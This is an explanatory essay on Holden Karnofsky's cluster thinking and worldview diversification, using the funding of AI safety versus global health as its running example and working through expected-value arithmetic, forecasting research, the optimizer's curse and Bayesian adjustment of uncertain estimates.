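# Cluster Thinking and Worldview Diversification in Decisions About AI

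## The problem of choosing between views that cannot be tested

Cluster thinking and worldview diversification are two methods for making decisions when well-informed people disagree and nobody can yet show who is right. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed both. Cluster thinking, from 2014, is a way of reaching a decision by looking at the question from several angles and limiting how far any one uncertain argument can sway the result. Worldview diversification, from 2016, is a way of spending money that puts significant resources behind each of several rival outlooks instead of backing only the best guess. By 2016 Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a funder that began paying for work on AI safety in 2015 and is now called Coefficient Giving. His examples included vaccines, caged hens and space colonization, but the debate over the dangers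 of advanced AI is about as clear a case of this kind of disagreement as any.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Some credences, such as those about coin tosses, are based on a long record, but a credence about an unprecedented event only summarises somebody's judgement. The usual arithmetic handles both in the same way, and much of the dispute over Karnofsky's methods is about whether it should.

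That arithmetic gives the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a 1% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 99% chance of achieving nothing has an expected value of 100 lives. Someone who goes by expected value alone prefers it to a grant that is certain to save 90. Economists call this attitude risk neutrality. Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, defends it for philanthropy, though it sounds reckless to anyone used to investing. He argues that a foundation that fails to do any good suffers nothing comparable to bankruptcy.

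People can form their credences by taking the inside view, which means reasoning from a causal account of how developers train an AI system, what it might end up pursuing and whether anyone could stop it. They can also take the outside view, which means reasoning from track records, similar cases and expert opinion. Neither method leads everyone to the same credence. On the outside view, for example, comparing advanced AI to past scares about new technology suggests a low credence, while comparing it to the arrival of a stronger competitor suggests a high one.

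### Why confidence is a poor guide

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Harford (2026) cites this alongside a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, the concerned participants, all of them specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records on other questions, gave 0.12%.

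An expert's confidence is not enough reason to adopt their view. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), one impressed by expert intuition and the other suspicious of it, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* on when it deserves trust. The domain must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have practiced in it for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under such conditions, and some of them could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Long-range political forecasters lack these conditions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed highly educated experts for about fifteen years and found that their long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

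Long-run forecasts about AI seem to fail both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, though the two were not writing about AI. Nobody has watched a series of civilizations build machines more capable than themselves, so nobody has had the chance to learn the cues, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until 2100. Tetlock's usual remedy for vague forecasts is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but Harford observes that this is not fully satisfactory when the event is human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict when AI will match people across the board, notes that even specialists have no track record on that question. Nobody can therefore check their calibration, meaning whether the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Tetlock is now involved in a project that also forecasts smaller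 AI disasters, including ones that kill as few as a thousand people, because people can observe the results. That may help in time, though it would still be a big step from those forecasts to forecasts of extinction.

An expert's certainty does not help us choose between such views either. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, regardless of its quality, so an expert can be very sure of a coherent story based on little evidence. They also describe "fractionated expertise", which means having real skill at some of a profession's tasks and none at others. An engineer may be excellent at training AI systems, but no one can show that the same engineer is better than most people at predicting how such systems will affect the world in 2060. Similarly, a forecaster's good record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to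 long-range questions about AI.

### A donor with two advisers

Suppose a donor has $100 million and two advisers who seem equally able and well informed. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, the other at 0.1%. The donor cannot test which estimate is better, gives them equal weight, and gets an average of 10.05%.

The alarmed adviser's estimate largely determines this average, even though it looks like a compromise. At 10.05%, the average is about half of the alarmed adviser's figure and 100 times the sceptic's. The sceptic could barely lower it, since an estimate of one in a million instead of one in a thousand would have reduced the average only from 10.05% to 10.00%. An estimate of 40% from the alarmed adviser would have roughly doubled it.

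Some invented numbers show what follows for the money. Say the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and $100 million spent on AI safety would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, however large the risk is. The alternative is a health programme that saves a life for every $5,000, and so 20,000 lives in all. (The price is realistic: Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that by GiveWell's estimate a few thousand dollars can avert the death of an infant.)

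| Credence the donor uses | Expected lives saved by AI safety | Lives saved by the health programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic's 0.1% | 800 | 20,000 |
| Average, 10.05% | 80,400 | 20,000 |
| Alarmed adviser's 20% | 160,000 | 20,000 |

The health programme wins by 25 to 1 on the sceptic's figure but loses by 4 to 1 on the average of the two advisers' figures, so the whole $100 million goes to AI safety, as the alarmed adviser wanted. AI safety comes out ahead whenever the weighted average is above 2.5%, so the donor could think the sceptic seven times as likely to be right and still fund it.

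High answers also raise the mean in real surveys. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures for comparison with the audience of a debate at Harvard. A funder who relied on the mean would be acting on a probability more than three times the median.

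A donor might be untroubled by all this. If the two advisers are equally likely to be right, there is an even chance that the risk is one in five, and that alone makes a risk of one in ten. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. On this view, the average treats both advisers fairly and reflects the donor's uncertainty about which is right. A risk-neutral donor also has little to fear if the sceptic is right, since the loss is some money and a chance to do a smaller good. Karnofsky mentions people who go much further and would put the far future first even if the arguments for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if they are sound.

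Another donor might hesitate to act on the average. Averaging favours whoever names the largest number, and an adviser risks nothing by naming a large number that nobody can check. Next year someone may give a bigger figure for a different catastrophe, and the money would have to move again. The donor also trusts the two advisers equally only for want of a better way to weigh them. The result even depends on the kind of average used. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two credences, is 1.4%. That is below the 2.5% line, so the whole $100 million would go to health. A donor who sees this may reasonably doubt that the calculation is reliable enough to settle the decision by itself. But if the alarmed adviser is right, a donor who funds health instead gives up an expected 160,000 lives to save 20,000.

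### The funder behind the proposals

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have been in a position similar to this donor's, but with far more money. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and the couple intend to give away most of their wealth within their lifetimes through their foundation, Good Ventures. A few years before they met Karnofsky, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were working at a hedge fund and looking for charities that would help the most people for the least money. They found little guidance, so in 2007 they started GiveWell to provide it. GiveWell recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health.

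Good Ventures partnered with GiveWell and hired no staff of its own. The partnership led to GiveWell Labs, which looked for riskier and longer-range ways to do good and grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Karnofsky, by then its former chief executive, left in April 2024. On 18 November 2025 the organization renamed itself Coefficient Giving and announced that its programmes would become funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It still backs very different causes. It and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*), and it still funds AI safety.

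In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health, and she did not fully share the urgency of colleagues who worked on AI safety. She changed her mind because she watched the evidence of AI progress accumulate and trusted the people closest to it, not because of any single argument. Anyone could see the progress, but how much danger it implies was, and still is, a matter of whose judgement to trust.

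### The two proposals

Karnofsky set out cluster thinking in 2014, while the funder was still GiveWell Labs, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. He contrasts it with sequence thinking, which means deciding by a single model that chains best guesses together, and accepting the result. The donor who averaged two credences, multiplied by eight billion and wrote the cheque was using sequence thinking. A cluster thinker would compare that calculation with other ways of judging the choice, such as what most experts advise or how similar charities have fared, and would weigh all the conclusions together, limiting the influence of the uncertain ones. The donor could still believe that 10% is the best available estimate, but an uncertain estimate would not decide the matter just because it is multiplied by a large number.

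In December 2016 Karnofsky proposed worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible. A worldview, in his sense, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The beliefs may concern facts, morals or method, and often concern all three. The two advisers differ over a fact, but a funder choosing between people and farm animals must also decide how much a hen's suffering counts. Under this policy, the donor with $100 million would pay for some AI safety and some health care, in shares that Karnofsky left open. He meant the policy for large funders, who run into diminishing returns (each further dollar spent on a cause does less good than the one before). He did not think it made sense for an individual giving $100,000 a year.

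Cluster thinking and worldview diversification are easy to confuse because either can stop a single outlook from dominating, but each can be used without the other. A donor who must give the whole $100 million to one charity can still use cluster thinking to choose it, and has nothing to diversify. A funder that has divided its budget among worldviews can let the staff in charge of each share follow as long a chain of best guesses as they like. Karnofsky connected the two methods in 2016, when he wrote that his uncertainty about worldviews was probably "something along the lines of cluster thinking" and that, with everything considered, he tended to place the plausible ones in the same ballpark of expected value. That judgement matters because, by his account, the expected-value case for splitting the money fails when one worldview's opportunities look orders of magnitude better than the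 rest.

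## How cluster thinking limits the weight of an uncertain argument

A donor using cluster thinking starts by listing perspectives on the choice. In Karnofsky's essay for GiveWell, a perspective can be an elaborate model, such as an expected-value calculation, or a crude comparison, such as "this plan resembles others that went badly". The donor notes which option each perspective supports and judges how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to hold after more information, better models and further thought. That judgement limits how much weight the perspective can get. The donor sets these limits before weighing the perspectives against each other and choosing.

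Robustness is easy to confuse with precision. An estimate of lives saved per dollar can be given to three decimal places and still change drastically when someone notices a missing factor. A rough impression that a charity has good managers, though imprecise, might hold up however much it is checked. Karnofsky admitted that he had not defined robustness very sharply. He also described a habit that often goes with cluster thinking, regression to normality, which means requiring more robust support for conclusions with stranger implications. One way to do this is to include "conventional wisdom is correct" among the perspectives being weighed.

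Karnofsky claimed no originality for this. He pointed to Tetlock, who had sorted political forecasters into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea, and foxes, who blend many smaller ones. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, had suggested combining several outside views and then adjusting the result for anything unusual about the case. For example, a visitor to San Francisco might choose a restaurant by combining online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual tastes, but should reconsider after eating a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, had compared relying on many weak arguments with relying on one relatively strong one. Christiano (2013), in *Beware brittle arguments*, had warned against arguments that depend on several uncertain propositions, such as some arguments that economic growth is harmful. Beckstead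 (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, had advised people to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence. Beckstead, who had also worked at GiveWell, in turn credited many of his ideas to Karnofsky.

### Vaccines or space colonization

Karnofsky's main example is a choice between two charities. Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Charity B does basic research that might improve the odds of people eventually colonizing space.

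A sequence thinker estimates the lives each charity saves per dollar. For Charity A, the estimate is the reduction in a child's risk of death divided by the cost of a vaccination. The sequence thinker halves this in case the charity has understated its costs or overstated its evidence, and halves it again for doubts about its competence. For Charity B, the sequence thinker guesses how much the research improves the odds of colonization and how many lives colonization would be worth, then applies much steeper discounts of 95% because the guesses are so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer Charity A, and 95% because charities like A have a better track record.

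Karnofsky used letters for the underlying estimates, then discounted Charity A's to a quarter of its original value and Charity B's to one 8,000th. Charity B still ranks higher in his example, which requires its original estimate to be more than 2,000 times Charity A's. An estimate that counts all the people who might one day live on other planets can easily be that high.

A cluster thinker starts from the same facts and chooses Charity A. The calculation for Charity A shows that it saves lives very cheaply, and the estimate is unlikely to be badly wrong, so it counts heavily in Charity A's favour. Charity B's estimated cost-effectiveness is higher still, but this counts only a little in its favour because the estimate is so uncertain. The cluster thinker also believes with some confidence that Charity A is the better organization, that experts favour it, and that similar charities have done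 well.

Both thinkers considered the experts and the track records. The sequence thinker used them to discount Charity B's number, but a large enough number still favors Charity B after any discount. The cluster thinker treated them as separate reasons and counted Charity B's number as just one more. The cluster thinker also didn't have to decide how likely space colonization is, because cluster thinking can reach a decision without settling many of the donor's beliefs.

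### What sandboxing does

Karnofsky calls this way of containing uncertain perspectives "sandboxing". In computing, a sandbox is a closed-off space where an untrusted program can run without damaging anything else. If an uncertain argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, sandboxing gives it no more weight than if it had implied 10 times, and the donor doesn't have to change their credences.

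The essay described Charity A as having more "certainty-weighted" factors in its favour, which suggested that certainty alone determines how much a perspective counts. Beckstead objected in the comments that such a rule might favour a transparent, excellently managed opera charity over a vaccination charity with average management. Karnofsky replied on 21 June 2014 that certainty sets only the maximum weight a perspective can have. A very uncertain argument can matter only a little. A moderately certain one can matter a lot if it points to something very important, and a highly certain one can matter overwhelmingly if the stakes are overwhelming. On this reading, the vaccination charity should usually rank above the opera charity, because the case for saving children's lives is both robust and important.

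A robust enough calculation can therefore still settle a decision by itself. Outside views are uncertain too, since experts are sometimes wrong and long trends sometimes end, so a solid calculation outweighs them. In some engineering problems the calculation is enough, and the two styles of thinking give the same answer. Their answers differ when an estimate is both extreme and uncertain, as it was for the donor with two advisers.

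### One bad link in a long chain

Karnofsky gives several reasons for expecting better decisions from cluster thinking, and the simplest is arithmetical. The economist Robin Hanson had defended paying for cryonics, the freezing of a body after death in the hope that future technology can revive it. He listed ten conditions that would all have to hold and gave nine of them a probability of 80% and the other 50%, which multiply to about 6.7%. In a passage that readers quoted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that even a 5% chance of revival was worth $125,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, about the price of the most expensive cryonics at the time.

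If just one of the ten conditions deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, Hanson's answer would fall to around one in a million. The same would happen if he had overlooked an eleventh condition that unlikely. One of his readers put lower guesses into the same ten steps and got 0.0000135%, roughly 500,000 times lower than Hanson's figure. (The reader then rounded this to one in a billion, though it is about one in seven million.)

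The arithmetic is right, and two people using the same ten steps did end up that far apart. Karnofsky also claims that correcting such mistakes will usually bring a conclusion back towards what is normal, but that depends on the mistake. Hanson's steps describe one route to revival. Accounting for a forgotten step on that route would lower the estimate, while accounting for a forgotten alternative route would raise it. A donor who sticks with a familiar charity also relies on a chain of assumptions, even if nobody has written it down.

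### Whether good forecasters think this way

The best-supported argument for cluster thinking is that it resembles what successful forecasters do. Karnofsky wrote that good prediction systems in politics, finance and software combine several models and avoid giving any one too much weight. He relied mainly on the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had drawn on Tetlock and said he worried whenever his forecasts differed radically from his competitors'. Karnofsky added that if one component of such a system disagreed with the others by a factor of ten billion, the likely cause would be a coding error.

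Tetlock's own research gives foxes some support. Among the experts he followed, foxes were more accurate, while years of experience and forecasting in one's own field made no difference, according to a summary of the study on Jason Collins's blog, *Expert Political judgment*. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed a later tournament in which 743 people made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events. Participants who were more open-minded, had more cognitive ability or knew more about politics were more accurate. Training also helped. It taught people to take the outside view and average several estimates, which is close to Karnofsky's advice, but it also covered historical trends, statistical models and common biases, so it is unclear how much averaging alone helped.

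Statisticians have studied how to combine forecasts for much longer, and their results give Karnofsky less support. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this work, reports that the simple average repeatedly outperforms more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) describes the same pattern. A common explanation is that people have to estimate the weights, and their errors reduce accuracy more than the right weights would have improved it. This supports consulting several models but casts doubt on weighting them by a personal sense of how robust they are.

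Weighting forecasts can help when the forecasters have track records. Tetlock explained in a class published by Edge (2015) that his team's algorithms gave extra weight to recent forecasts by the people with the best records. A donor choosing between AI safety and vaccines has no comparable scores for the perspectives they are considering.

Tetlock's algorithms then "extremized" the result, pushing the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. A plain average of probability forecasts is usually not extreme enough, as *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) points out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why, using a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips come up heads. Each expert should now give heads a probability of two-thirds on the next flip, so the average is also two-thirds. Someone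 who knew about both flips would say three-quarters. If the experts had seen the same flip, two-thirds would have been correct.

The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters, the most accurate people in these tournaments, often needs little or no extremizing. Their forecasts are probably already close to what someone with all the team's information would forecast.

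A cluster thinker has the same problem. When independent perspectives agree, the donor should be more confident than any one of them would justify. But perspectives are often less independent than they look. If experts favour Charity A mainly because similar charities have done well, then counting both the experts' view and those charities' record is close to counting one reason twice.

None of this research tests sandboxing itself. Forecasters in the tournaments estimated the probability that events would happen, which cannot exceed 100%. Sandboxing is meant for estimates of how much good an action would do, which have no upper limit.

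### Arguments from analogy and experience

Karnofsky's other arguments rest on analogies and on his own impressions. In one, a drunk person thinks of an argument that jumping off something high would bring great benefits. The drunk could try to discount the argument because of the alcohol, but would be guessing at the discount while still drunk. It would be safer to have a fixed limit on what any uncertain argument can justify. Karnofsky concedes that the analogy fits less well the more highly people rate their own judgement, but adds that they easily overrate it. The drunk must also judge how robust an argument is while drunk, so the limit only helps someone who can still tell which arguments are shaky, or who falls back on normal behaviour without trying to tell.

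He also argues that the worse the means, the more robust the case for the ends must be, though he does not want to rule out harmful means altogether. He suggests that some violent fanatics let one overriding concern justify almost anything, and mentions people who used Marxist reasoning to defend extremely damaging actions. He admits that a Marxist could overestimate how robust Marxism is. He also gives only illustrations, and does not count the times a single overriding argument led people to do good. The argument matters most for actions that clearly hurt someone, so it helps little in choosing between vaccines and space research.

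The argument about unknown unknowns is closer to a donor's situation. Karnofsky expects most of the effects of a donation to come from things that nobody listed beforehand. A calculation leaves these effects out, but an outside view might reflect them indirectly. In his experience, expert opinion is often a good guide to what arguments he has not yet thought of will support, and following common-sense morality often turns out well for unforeseen reasons. He offers only his impression as evidence for the first claim, but researchers could test it by checking whether experts' early verdicts on new ideas held up as more arguments came in.

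Karnofsky also compares giving to investing. An amateur who thinks a share is underpriced should usually trust the market price over their own reasoning, however convincing that reasoning seems. Similarly, he says that when people know little about a subject, their departures from the status quo are unlikely to be good ideas, no matter how large the promised benefit. But investors make money by correcting the stock market's mistakes, and nobody earns a comparable profit by correcting the mistakes of donors. GiveWell's founders, for instance, had found little to defer to. Karnofsky allows for this, since he also says that an inefficient market takes little talent to beat, but a donor still has to work out how efficient the market is before knowing how much to defer.

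His last argument, which he expected to persuade the fewest people, was that sequence thinkers tend to settle on a best guess and stop exploring. Their models often depend on a few quantities, such as the value of space colonization, that are especially hard to learn more about. Cluster thinkers see most uncertain decisions as close, so they find many questions worth investigating. Anyone who wants to convince them also has to do more research, because a larger estimate alone will not persuade them.

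### Why Karnofsky still wanted sequence thinking

Karnofsky still believed that the world had a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. He used sequence thinking to come up with ideas and examine them, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. A cluster thinker can give weight to an expected-value calculation only after somebody has built it. Calculations also make assumptions explicit so that other people can challenge them, whereas outside views often come from experience that is hard to describe. He had noticed that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions at first but eventually understand a subject deeply, while cluster thinkers often start with sensible beliefs but improve much less as they study it.

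He had reason to worry about dismissing long arguments too quickly. He at first resisted three ideas that looked to him like naive chains of logic: that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, that letting more workers migrate could bring large gains, and that people focused on the long-term future were right about which global catastrophes to fear most. He later decided that supporters of these ideas had researched them more thoroughly than he had realized, and he came to regard all three as extremely important.

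An argument can therefore leave the sandbox if its supporters make it less uncertain, but showing that nobody has found a flaw in it is not enough. Karnofsky says that he and many others took the case for giving to poor countries more seriously once they learned that sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life, though higher than the charities' own figures, were still impressively low. Learning that aid agencies had been behind the eradication of smallpox also helped.

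Sometimes he would even act on an idea he would reject using cluster thinking, as long as this helped people test and improve the idea and did not get in the way of a better bet. He and Hassenfeld had started GiveWell in this spirit, believing that many of their theories about influencing donors were probably wrong. Someone with few resources might make one or two such bets. He was already close to worldview diversification when he wrote that a funder with influence over a lot of money could support several causes at once, even if the assumptions behind them contradicted each other.

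### GiveWell's later use of the method

Almost a decade after the essay, GiveWell still appealed to cluster thinking in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023), a response to critics who wanted it to model uncertainty more explicitly. One of them, Noah Haber, was worried about the "optimizer's curse", in which a funder that picks the programmes with the highest estimates tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance. The error tends to be largest for the noisiest estimates. Haber suggested ranking programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the range of plausible results.

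GiveWell turned this down. It prefers to correct the individual inputs to its models. For example, one trial found that deworming children raised their income as adults, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that gain. It then looks beyond the model, asking whether experts it trusts are excited about the programme, whether the reasoning makes intuitive sense and whether the charity has a good record. It does not always convert the answers into the same units as its cost-effectiveness estimates. Citing the 2014 essay, it argues that "cluster-style thinking" handles unknown unknowns better and is closer to how successful forecasters work. It supports the comparison with forecasters only with a passage from Silver that Karnofsky had already quoted. GiveWell also spoke to decision-makers at three investment firms and a global health organization, none of whom would base a decision entirely on a model.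 The sample is small, and the interviews don't show that this approach leads to better decisions.

GiveWell still gives the most weight to its cost-effectiveness estimate, and it uses other perspectives partly to check that estimate. If a model implies that one programme is twice as good as another and staff find this hard to believe, they look for the inputs responsible and reconsider them. This is a weak test of sandboxing, because a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of 100,000. GiveWell also says that it cannot tell whether most of its corrections bring it closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values. It has not settled which considerations from outside the model to rely on or how much weight to give them.

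## Mathematical models of the limit

GiveWell leaves the weight of each consideration to judgement, but Karnofsky tried in 2011 and again in 2014 to show that a limit on the influence of uncertain estimates follows from ordinary probability theory. If it does, cluster thinking is a rough shortcut to what a careful expected-value maximizer would do. The limit follows only under certain assumptions about how fast an estimate's error grows with the size of its claim and how a donor's perspectives relate to one another.

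### Adjusting an estimate for its unreliability

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky describes a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The average alone favors the new one, which seems wrong because three reviews are so little evidence. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, addressed this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all its beers, to each beer's real ones. By that formula, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

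The imaginary reviews serve as a prior, which is what someone expects of a case before looking at the evidence specific to it. Estimates of a charity's impact don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used their likely error instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Call each estimate e and its standard error u, which is roughly how far off one should expect it to be. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best way to combine the estimates is

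combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) / (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting. An estimate with ten times the standard error of another gets a hundredth of the other's weight. The prior counts as one of the estimates, with its standard deviation used as the standard error.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 0, representing an average charity rather than a useless one, and a standard deviation of s. A donor who hears a claim e with standard error u should expect a value of e × s²/(s² + u²). This means halving the claim if u equals s, and keeping a tenth of it if u is three times s.

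The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that all of this is consistent with maximizing expected value. It only means that people should calculate expected value properly, just as someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. Amodei thought that this understated the practical difficulty, because some benefits, such as those of promoting the rule of law, are so hard to calculate that trying to do so explicitly is like explaining the Second World War by simulating elementary particles.

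### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Decision analysts had reached the same formula by studying the optimizer's curse, the problem that Haber later raised with GiveWell. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) showed that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. If three options are all truly worth 0 and each is estimated with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. For true values one unit apart, the paper first reported an average disappointment of 0.22, which a correction raised to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler 2007).

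The statistician Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse* that the chooser is disappointed because they were too optimistic about the result. The choice itself wasn't necessarily bad, since adjusting all the estimates leaves their order unchanged if they are equally reliable and have the same prior.

The order can change when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for "grounded" charities and 200 for "speculative" ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives on average.

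Smith and Winkler propose the same adjustment as Karnofsky. In titotal's simulation, the adjustment multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving commented that the optimizer's curse is probably an issue for Coefficient Giving too, and is one reason among many to find worldview diversification attractive.

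### How a discount becomes a cap

In titotal's simulation, a speculative estimate loses four-fifths of its value whether it is 400 lives or 400 million, so a charity with a large enough estimate still wins, as Charity B did. The discount would limit the influence of large estimates only if the error grew with the size of the claim.

Karnofsky assumed that it does. If a rough calculation implies that an action is worth X, he reasoned, the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, so the standard error is about X. More generally, let the error be k times the claim. Putting ke in place of u gives

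adjusted estimate = e × s² / (s² + k²e²)

When the claim is small, s² is the larger term in the denominator and the adjusted estimate stays close to the claim. As the claim grows, the adjusted estimate rises to a maximum of s/(2k), which it reaches when the claim equals s/k. For much larger claims, k²e² dominates the denominator and the adjusted estimate is roughly s²/(k²e), which shrinks as the claim grows.

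The table shows what a donor should believe on three assumptions about the error, with s and k both equal to 1.

| Claim | Error always 1 | Error is the square root of the claim | Error equals the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.00001 |

Karnofsky's assumption, in the last column, is harsher than sandboxing, which would treat claims of 10 and 100,000 alike. Under his assumption, the claim of 100,000 ends up almost 10,000 times weaker than the claim of 10. He considered this a strength. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Karnofsky wrote that a threat to harm one person should carry more weight than a threat to harm 100. He also thought his assumption explained why discounts chosen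 by hand fail. Allowing a 99.99% chance that an estimate is worthless applies the same discount however extreme the estimate becomes, even though it sounds cautious.

Later that year, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky extended the model to several independent estimates of the same charity, all equally rough and giving the same figure. The highest possible adjusted value then rises with the square root of the number of estimates. Four estimates double it from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. A donor with poor information therefore gains more from checking a charity in new ways than from finding one with a higher estimate. Karnofsky warned that cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to rely on the same data and simplifications.

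Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the claim, and suggested half the claim or its square root instead. Half the claim only doubles the peak. The square root changes the shape of the curve, because the adjusted estimate then levels off and never falls, which is the closest of the three to sandboxing. If the error grows any more slowly than the square root, there is no ceiling at all. (An error of c × eᵃ makes the adjusted estimate of a large claim about (s²/c²) × e¹⁻²ᵃ, which keeps growing unless a is at least one half.)

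Karnofsky replied that the chance that the charity is really no better than average stays the same for every claim only if errors are proportional to the claim, which seemed reasonable to him for back-of-the-envelope estimates. Another reader, Ron Noble, found the consequences odd because a normal error is symmetrical. The more strongly a calculation suggests that a charity is the best ever, the more seriously the donor must take the possibility that it is the worst ever. With a claim of 1,000 and an error of 1,000, the calculation on its own leaves a chance of about 2% that the true value is below −1,000. Karnofsky granted that the model was a simplification but said that nobody had offered a better one with different implications. The cap depends on how the errors in real estimates grow, which he had not measured.

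### What to expect before seeing the evidence

The prior drew objections too. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, pointed out that a normal prior puts the chance of a charity being more than seven standard deviations above the median at one in hundreds of billions. No evidence could then persuade a donor that smallpox vaccination had done vastly more good than a typical charity. He added that if humanity has a long and populous future, some precautions against extinction, such as tracking asteroids, must be immensely valuable. The prior makes such value all but impossible, so someone who accepts it could infer, without investigating, that humanity has no such future.

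Karnofsky answered that he had used the normal distribution for simplicity and that other distributions would give the same broad picture. He thought the key question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises, though he had not proved this. The algebra supports him when errors are proportional to the claim. A claim of X then barely helps distinguish ordinary values from values near X, so the possibility of a value near X adds roughly X times its prior probability to the adjusted estimate. As X grows, this addition shrinks if the probability falls as 1/X², but grows without limit if the probability falls only as 1/√X.

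He also called a log-normal prior "quite defensible", meaning one that is normal when impact is measured in orders of magnitude. Switching to this prior matters because the formula then discounts large claims severely but doesn't cap them. Suppose charities typically differ from the median charity by a factor of 10, and estimates are typically off by a factor of 100. Applied to the logarithms, the formula keeps a fifth of the claim's orders of magnitude. A claim of 10¹⁰ times the median charity's impact shrinks to 100 times, but a claim of 10⁵⁰ times shrinks only to 10¹⁰. To get a cap, the donor must assume that the error, measured in orders of magnitude, also grows with the claim.

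The choice of prior can determine the outcome, as Karnofsky knew. He believed that BeerAdvocate had once used more imaginary reviews, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number. It isn't clear whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average of all charities. Karnofsky preferred to set the prior by intuition, which he thought took in more information than he could write down.

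Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, by a former GiveWell analyst who was in charge of its main cost-effectiveness models, objects that this is no longer a Bayesian method. Smith and Winkler's remedy suits organizations that have many past estimates and have measured the outcomes. Donors rarely have such data, especially for novel causes. Anyone who really had a prior could write it down and do the calculation, so the analyst thinks Karnofsky was describing ordinary critical thinking and giving it a mathematical name.

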